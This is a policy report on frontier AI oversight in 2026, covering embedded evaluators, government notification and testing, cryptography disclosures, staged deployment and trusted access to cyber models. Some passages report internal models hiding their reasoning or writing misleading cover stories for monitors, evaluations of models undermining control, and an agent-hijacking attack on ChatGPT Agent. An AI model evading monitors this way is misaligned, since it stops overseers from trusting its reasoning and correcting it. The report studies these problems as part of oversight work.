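In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, several companies proposed letting outsiders work in their offices. Anthropic pledged to do this, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

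The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), welcomed these pledges and cited similar calls from the heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but none from Meta or Amazon. More than 100 people signed it, asking companies to use several evaluating organisations, let them disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and give them full editorial control. The signatories also said evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

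OpenAI published its own list of four priority areas and seven principles a few days later. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible if a finding could help an attacker, but harder to justify for findings about the company's conduct.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

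Evaluators inside a company need employees to speak frankly to them. A dispute in October raised doubts about how safely OpenAI's staff could do so.

On 8 October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter they had sent to the company's leadership. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work required a high degree of trust.

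The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but gave him no further details. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the researchers also feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

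OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge whether they broke a reasonable rule. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something they should not. But if staff don't know what they may share, many will tell evaluators less.

### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

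Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how they will look for attempts by models to undermine efforts to align or control them. They plan to examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can examine checkpoints and monitoring records from the run and set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks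 this looks much like contract work. If he is right, Goodfire would struggle to meet the open letter's condition on other business.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the clearest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff judge how well OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' chains of thought. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and office space.

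Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main advantage of working inside a company is being able to study such models before release, so the public will not see some of the most valuable results. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, and it will be up to the committee to act on anything the public cannot see.

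Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes it hard for a worried employee to raise a problem discreetly, which matters more after the October dismissals. OpenAI responds that assessors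 can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz considers the pilot worthwhile and the choice of organisations credible, but does not think it fulfils Altman's promise. By early December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If so, Apollo's right to explain these limits will be especially important, because readers could otherwise mistake an inconclusive test for a clean result.

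### Proposals for standards and audits

Currently, each company chooses its testers and negotiates the terms, so the word "independent" can describe very different amounts of access. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who founded the auditing institute AVERI, and his colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to make these differences clear, so that readers would know how far to rely on an auditor's approval. The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. At the highest, auditors would check a company continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tried to deceive them.

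The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has concentrated on minimum conditions for outside testing. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page, which also lists the forum's December 2025 standard and checklist, AEF-1. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to report the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard allows serious conflicts of interest because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore be hoping for a job at the company it is judging. The standard also cannot remove testers' fear of losing future access if they write a harsh report. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may reduce employment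 conflicts, but the company still decides whom to invite back.

Testers who take payment from developers depend on the companies they judge, while those who refuse it need another source of funding. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the forum's members rely on charities with close ties to the AI industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would address both payment and developers' power to choose their own evaluators, though the clearinghouse would itself need funding.

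When auditors see more confidential material, they can check a company's claims better but publish less of their evidence, even if they are well funded. The public must then trust the auditors' judgement, which makes auditors' conflicts of interest more serious. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the main causes of risk and do more to protect AI companies than people.

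There are also too few auditors. OpenAI itself wants more organisations with the expertise, stable funding and security to do this work. Strict independence rules would reduce the number further, because many experienced testers have ties to the industry. Requiring deep audits of every developer at once could therefore cause delays or superficial work. Starting with the most capable models would put less strain on the available auditors and give new ones a chance to gain experience.

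## What governments are told and what they test

Unlike private testers, governments can compare a model's answers with classified weapons research and order federal agencies to replace their encryption, provided they learn of a danger in time. Companies inform governments mainly by notifying them when a model reaches a capability threshold, sending regular reports that stay wholly or partly confidential, and letting government institutes test models, usually before release. Incident reports follow separate rules.

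| Channel | What the company provides | Who receives it | When | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold notice, under Google's framework | "Relevant information", which may include test results and planned safeguards | "Appropriate" authorities | No deadline | Prepare or warn others; the framework gives it no say over the model |
| Internal-use summary, under California's SB 53 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Read it in confidence; the law gives it no power to stop the use |
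| Model report, under the EU's Code of Practice | The company's risk assessment and safeguards for a model | The European Commission's AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with later updates | Ask for more information and help enforce the AI Act |
| Government testing | Access to the model, sometimes with weaker safeguards | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the UK AI Security Institute | Usually before release | Tell the company and other officials what it found; it cannot formally block a release |

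### Notice that a model has reached a threshold

Google's policy explicitly covers telling the authorities about a dangerous model, but only if Google concludes that the model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material" risk to overall public safety. Google then "aim[s]" to share relevant information with them where this would help make frontier AI safer.

The word "unmitigated" narrows the clause considerably. Google releases a model that has reached one of these levels only after judging the remaining risk acceptable, so a released model would rarely qualify unless its safeguards later failed. The clause matters most for models still in development or available only to Google's staff. Even then, Google could decide its safeguards were good enough and tell nobody, although officials might well want to know that such a model exists. The clause does not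 cover models that reach only the lower Tracked Capability Levels.

The information Google might send includes the model's characteristics, the design and results of its tests, and Google's plans for reducing the risk. Google does not name an agency or set a deadline, and it may withhold material for reasons of confidentiality, security or commercial sensitivity.

Anthropic's 2025 policy committed it to notifying a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, the company's basic level of safeguards. The current policy, version 3.4, has no equivalent commitment. Its eight governance commitments cover matters such as briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, protection for staff who report violations, and a roughly annual outside check that the company has followed its own procedures. One appendix deals with competitors and the other with the old safety levels,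 and neither mentions notifying the government. The changelog doesn't record the removal, though its entry for the February 2026 rewrite refers readers to a separate summary.

The old promise to notify officials had already lost some of its value because Anthropic began applying the next level of protections, ASL-3, in May 2025. After that, officials would have learned little from a notice that a new model also needed them. Anthropic could have tied the promise to a higher threshold instead of dropping it. The closest equivalent in the current policy is a plan for models that cross the threshold for new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic intends to identify the most worrying ways an attack could happen and share recommendations with policymakers for detecting and responding to them. Officials would learn about a type of threat, but not necessarily about a particular model.

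Officials can also read Anthropic's public Risk Reports and the updates it publishes between them. These only partly replace direct notice, because the public text may omit the details a government would most need.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no clause on notifying governments when a model reaches a threshold. It does say that OpenAI may use government feedback when identifying risks and plans to consult national security officials about nuclear and radiological dangers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for hacking in September 2026, it announced the rating publicly and said it would soon release the model broadly, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. A public announcement informs all governments at the same time but gives them no advance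 notice. OpenAI may have briefed officials beforehand, but its framework did not require it to.

All seven core companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, also signed the 2024 Seoul commitments. If details are too sensitive to publish, the commitments ask companies to share them with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Each company can decide what is appropriate.

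EU law requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training. This threshold is much easier to apply than one based on a judgement about dangerous abilities, but the Commission learns from the notice only that the model is large.

### Regular reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

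The recipient is an emergency management agency, better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes than on software. SB 53 requires the agency to provide a confidential way to submit the summaries and to limit access to staff who need to know what they contain. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The agency can use them to prepare for an emergency, but the law does not let it order a company to stop using a model.

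The summaries address a serious gap, since a model used only inside the company may have no system card and no outside users to notice its faults. If the company publishes nothing like Anthropic's Risk Reports, the summary may be the only regular written account of such models that outsiders receive.

How much the office learns depends on how carefully each company assesses itself. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" but does not specify which tests to run or how much detail to include, so a developer that looks only briefly at its internal models will have little to summarise. The developer must still publish its approach to internal-use risk, including the risk that a model evades oversight. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models "in some cases" for that risk. The framework does not mention the summaries, so the public cannot learn from it what schedule OpenAI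 follows for submitting them.

In Europe, companies that have signed the Code of Practice give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on each model the code covers. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. It also updates a report if something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as a major incident or further training that changes the model's abilities.

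The European reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission has much more power than California's emergency office. It can demand information and, in serious cases, restrict or recall a model. However, companies write these reports for models they are putting on the European market, so an internal model might not appear in one until it is nearly ready for release.

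### Testing by government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small body within the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The May announcement did not include Meta or Amazon.

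Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and research their abilities and security. Developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

The agreements are voluntary, though companies may have felt some pressure to sign. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that CAISI announced the new ones a day after reports that the administration was considering making developers get clearance for new models. In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the framework to recent break-ins by AI agents. The White House did not publish the framework, according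 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell which results would cause concern or what officials would do about them.

CAISI has since become less open. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration uses "super intelligence" as a general term for AI. In November, the Associated Press reported in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Without published research, the public can no longer judge whether the center's tests are good.

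The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also tests models by agreement with developers, but it has no power to block a release. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result applies only to poorly protected networks.

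Government testers can also find faults that a company can repair. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could take over the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The testing was useful even though CAISI had no formal authority over OpenAI, because the company had a strong incentive to fix the flaws.

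Companies may have less reason to cooperate if a finding would delay a profitable release. In such cases the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive US government systems, may have more influence than CAISI. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but he does not name them or explain what legal authority it used. If he is right, government testing is sometimes less voluntary than the published agreements suggest.

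### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time. In the summer of 2026, AI companies and the US government began private talks about how quickly unreleased models were getting better at such problems. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that progress was much faster than expected, according to VandeHei. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

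None of the companies' threshold clauses clearly required this disclosure. Anthropic's four capability thresholds do not include hacking or code-breaking. OpenAI has thresholds for hacking, but its governance framework does not require notice when a model reaches them. Google's clause would apply only if the company thought a model posed an unmitigated risk. The companies seem to have made the disclosure largely voluntarily, which is reassuring about their conduct but suggests that the written clauses miss an important kind of danger.

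In response, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The New York Times reported the request on 3 December, weeks after it was made, and Faisal (2026) summarises that account in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

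On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI and disputed the reports of a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Nobody has published the request. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as a pause, since officials could regard moving research to a small supervised team as a precaution, while researchers outside that team would experience it as a pause.

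The public warnings were confusing too. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), on 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on some post-quantum encryption, the newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. Two days later the NSA, citing private disclosures from AI companies, urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum encryption. Eight technology companies backed the call.

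On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". But in its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out. Both statements could be true if the danger was serious but not immediate. Investors were alarmed anyway, and the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

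On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and were not an immediate threat to the public. They were also unrelated to the attack that Anthropic had announced on 30 November.

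The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not name the affected algorithms, say exactly when they had made the discoveries, or mention a request to pause. They endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests they would resist a long pause.

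### Whether such briefings should be confidential

The cryptography case shows why a company might tell the government before it tells everyone. Publishing the method would help attackers before defenders had time to respond. Security researchers normally tell a product's maker about a flaw privately and publish once the maker has fixed it. A weakness in the mathematics can't be fixed, so organisations around the world have to replace the encryption. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, don't expect to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027. This is a good reason to keep the method secret for a long time, but also to warn the public early.

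A government can make that warning more credible and help coordinate the response. VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and technical skill to test leading models and handle a sudden encryption crisis, and he calls the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking". Companies may also be more candid in private, where they can discuss an unreleased model without revealing trade secrets or frightening their customers.

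The main drawback of withholding details of the December findings is that independent experts cannot check the claims, so the public has only the companies' and the government's word that there is no immediate danger. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature method, and a better attack on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. As the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, anyone could verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was subtler and took more expert judgement to verify.

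Secrecy also leaves the people who have to act with less information than the people who found the problem. Much of this harm is limited because the advice is to move to the post-quantum standards whichever algorithm is weak. But an organisation that cannot replace everything at once would like to know what to replace first. Bitcoin users, for example, depend on elliptic-curve cryptography to prove that they own their coins, and The Rupture Brief notes that the joint statement does not specify whether elliptic-curve cryptography is affected.

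The NSA has a conflict of interest as well. Its code-breakers could exploit a weakness that its defenders would want everyone to fix, so the agency might prefer to keep a discovery secret for longer than public safety requires. In this case it did issue a warning, sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. This counts in the agency's favour, but outsiders cannot tell how it handled any cases that did not become public.

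A company that briefs the government also gives officials a chance to pressure it. The government is a customer, a regulator and a source of favours, so a company may find it hard to refuse even an informal request. Such requests could prevent a disaster, but officials could also use them to favour a friendly company or suppress embarrassing research. VandeHei compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". A public regulator would normally have to give reasons and follow known rules, and a company could challenge its decisions in court. Bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models openly, but none has become law.

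The White House Accord adds a political obligation but does not settle these questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a plan built around independent audits and internal controls. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the Accord on 5 December when he urged AI companies to act responsibly and cooperate with the government.

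The signatories have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Auditors with security clearance could check what a company had told the government and what the government had asked for in return, without revealing an attack. It is unclear whether the Accord's auditors will have that job.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs solely on trust in institutions. Governments and companies could apply the same principle to confidential briefings without publishing dangerous methods. They could promptly disclose that a briefing took place and whether officials asked for a delay, then set a date for releasing the technical details. The joint statement of 5 December disclosed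 the briefing, months after the talks began, but not whether officials had asked for a delay. It also set no date for releasing the technical details.

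## Who may use the most capable models

A new model usually reaches people in stages. Researchers first work with it in a closed environment, and then other employees use it in their jobs. After that, the company may offer it to vetted customers before releasing it to the public. At each stage, more people can misuse the model and the model can access more systems, so someone at the company has to approve the next step.

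### Approval before each stage

Under the rules OpenAI published in November 2026, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions at each stage. The Safety Advisory Group may also check them, but this seems to be optional.

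During research, OpenAI assumes that it cannot yet rely on a model's training to prevent harm. It runs the model in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with no internet connection. The model may not have finished its safety training, and researchers sometimes use it on a much larger scale than customers do. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 AI agents work together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

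Moving a model to staff use is a significant step because employees use it outside the sandbox, for instance through a staff version of ChatGPT, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Employees do not need the model's weights for this, and separate controls protect those. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to see how the new model tends to behave.

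OpenAI also applies the same classifiers to staff as to the public. These are separate programs that screen for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models do for staff, especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

OpenAI then draws on evidence from its staff's use of a model when deciding whether to release it publicly. It reviews the alerts its monitors raised, runs further safety tests, and attacks its own safeguards with an automated system. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

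Evidence from staff use is only as reliable as the monitoring. OpenAI's monitors work best when a model writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning. But *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. If a model does this, a period of staff use without detected problems would be much weaker evidence that a public release is safe.

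At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer use the company's risk assessment to decide whether to deploy a model. The officer also checks major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy. If staff begin using a risky new model between two Risk Reports, Anthropic must publicly explain in the next one how it decided to allow this and whether the decision still looks reasonable. By then, employees may have been using the model for months, although the 30-day rule for much riskier models may lead to an earlier analysis.

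Employees can also misuse a model, and their tools may have fewer restrictions than the public product. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting around its internal usage rules. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development centrally and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, which helps catch insiders but may not stop them in time.

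Google's framework requires a review of safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, so an employee could have access to a dangerous model before anyone has completed that review.

### How trusted access works

Safeguards against hacking also obstruct legitimate security work. In August 2026, many defenders were facing high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Trusted access is meant to help vetted users avoid these refusals.

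In October 2024, Anthropic set out two criteria for the vetting: how trustworthy the partner is overall, and how beneficial the intended use is. A partner could therefore fail on either criterion, for example because its project is too dangerous or because the people behind it are unknown. Anthropic described the vetting as a "compensating control", meaning that the check on the user makes up for the weaker check on each request. That description was not binding, but the current policy commits Anthropic to maintain or improve on protections that include exempting trusted users from classifiers.

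An exemption of this kind removes only one layer of safeguards, since the model's training can still lead it to refuse. OpenAI has measured how much each layer matters in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, gives users a general-purpose model without some of the outer safeguards. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, adds models that OpenAI has trained to do security work and to refuse less often.

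OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, complied with 1.5% of them under normal safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specially trained model available through Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%. For the riskiest work, then, removing the filters made almost no difference, and nearly all the extra help came from the specially trained model.

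One of OpenAI's sample requests asks for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts cookies saved by Chrome. A security team could use this to test its company's laptops, but a thief could use it to take over accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to help. The test measures compliance, so a high score does not show that the requests were legitimate or that defenders benefited from the answers.

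OpenAI has since become stricter about its newest general models. By the end of November, Daybreak Blue alone no longer relaxed the safeguards on several of them:

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with some exceptions inside organisations approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
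| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

#### Vetting

An organisation applies by describing its security work and how it wants to use the models. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona, an identity-checking service, then emails the organisation to verify that it is a real business. OpenAI also checks eligibility and suitability itself before deciding which tier, if any, to approve. Buying other OpenAI products does not guarantee approval.

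Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Daybreak Blue, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. Since September, they have also had to protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password much less useful. Otherwise, an attacker who failed the vetting could break into the account of someone who passed.

After approval, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and anyone using Codex through a ChatGPT account has to turn it on as well. Organisations with Daybreak Red must use single sign-on, so that staff log in through one company-controlled system. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts automated requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

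#### Monitoring

A developer learns who a customer is by vetting them, but the customer may later misuse the model or lose control of it. OpenAI therefore requires users to limit their work to systems they own or have permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into products for their own customers, because OpenAI would then be serving people it had not vetted.

Monitoring is harder when customers have Zero Data Retention, which limits the data OpenAI stores about their requests. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit access for these customers and for those who reach its models through another company's platform. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with Zero Data Retention now generally also need a system called Private Safety Processing.

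The model may also go beyond what an honest user asked for. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits its user sets, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Another protection, Auto-Review, checks an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI generally requires its own staff to use Auto-Review in Codex. In August it only "strongly" encouraged Daybreak customers to do so, even though they had models with weaker safeguards.

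OpenAI uses the same approach in biology. It offers GPT-6 Rosalind, a life sciences model, only to vetted researchers and counts that restriction among its protections against attackers.

#### Withdrawal

A customer's administrator can turn Daybreak off for a person or project at any time. It is much less clear how OpenAI itself withdraws access. Its programme overview and onboarding guide list no grounds for removal and describe no appeal procedure.

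In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user describes passing the checks, receiving a welcome email and losing access a day later without explanation. When the user tried to repeat the verification, the account appeared as ineligible. Another user reports the same problem. These may have been technical faults, but a security team that relies on the model in an emergency needs to know why it might lose access and how quickly it could regain it.

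### How many people get access

Anthropic and OpenAI at first differed widely on how many defenders to trust with their most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for hacking, so it does not appear to have required this restriction.

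That same month, OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria such as identity checks. But it still makes some subjective decisions, such as assessing an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This factor is likely to favour well-known security firms over a small hospital's IT department.

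The two approaches have since moved closer together. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it had rated Critical for hacking, on 5 November, it began with a select group of Daybreak Red customers and said it would extend access to the rest. OpenAI has not said how many organisations are in the first group. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 known flaws in the Linux operating system and turned 948 of them into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same tools.

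Giving a small group access first makes sense if its members maintain software that many others use, because all of those users benefit from the fixes. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as highly severe, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon afterwards. The fixes made Firefox users safer without their needing access to the model. This argument is weaker for flaws in an organisation's own systems, such as a badly configured network, because nobody else is likely to find or fix them.

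Cost also limits who can use the models. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, which it hopes defenders will use within six months. OpenAI invites critical infrastructure organisations, non-profits and volunteers who maintain open-source software to apply. The subsidies should help those who cannot afford the models, but applicants still need OpenAI's approval and enough skilled staff to act on the findings.

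### Copying a model through its answers

Even perfect protection of a model's weights would not stop a rival from copying some of its abilities. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The rival needs only an ordinary customer's access.

The copy is usually imperfect. The rival needs a reasonably good model to start with, and that model learns mainly the skills that the questions exercised. But learning skills from a stronger model's answers can be much cheaper than working out how to develop them from scratch. The rival can then release its model without the original developer's filters, monitoring or vetting.

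Filters make it harder for a rival to copy dangerous knowledge directly, since the rival cannot save an answer that the model never gave. They do little to stop the rival from copying general skills in programming or reasoning, which it could later apply to hacking. Trusted accounts are particularly valuable for distillation because they provide answers that the public cannot get. Daybreak's ban on resale and its restrictions on who can send requests may therefore help prevent distillation as well as misuse.

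OpenAI looks for distillation after a model's release. 日本時事新聞 reports that AI agents and human reviewers search for suspicious users and can combine information from several accounts. Combining this information is important because a rival can spread its questions over many accounts so that none stands out. Developers can also hide a model's chain of thought, which would otherwise be useful training material. But OpenAI can close an account only after finding it, and the rival keeps the answers it has already collected.

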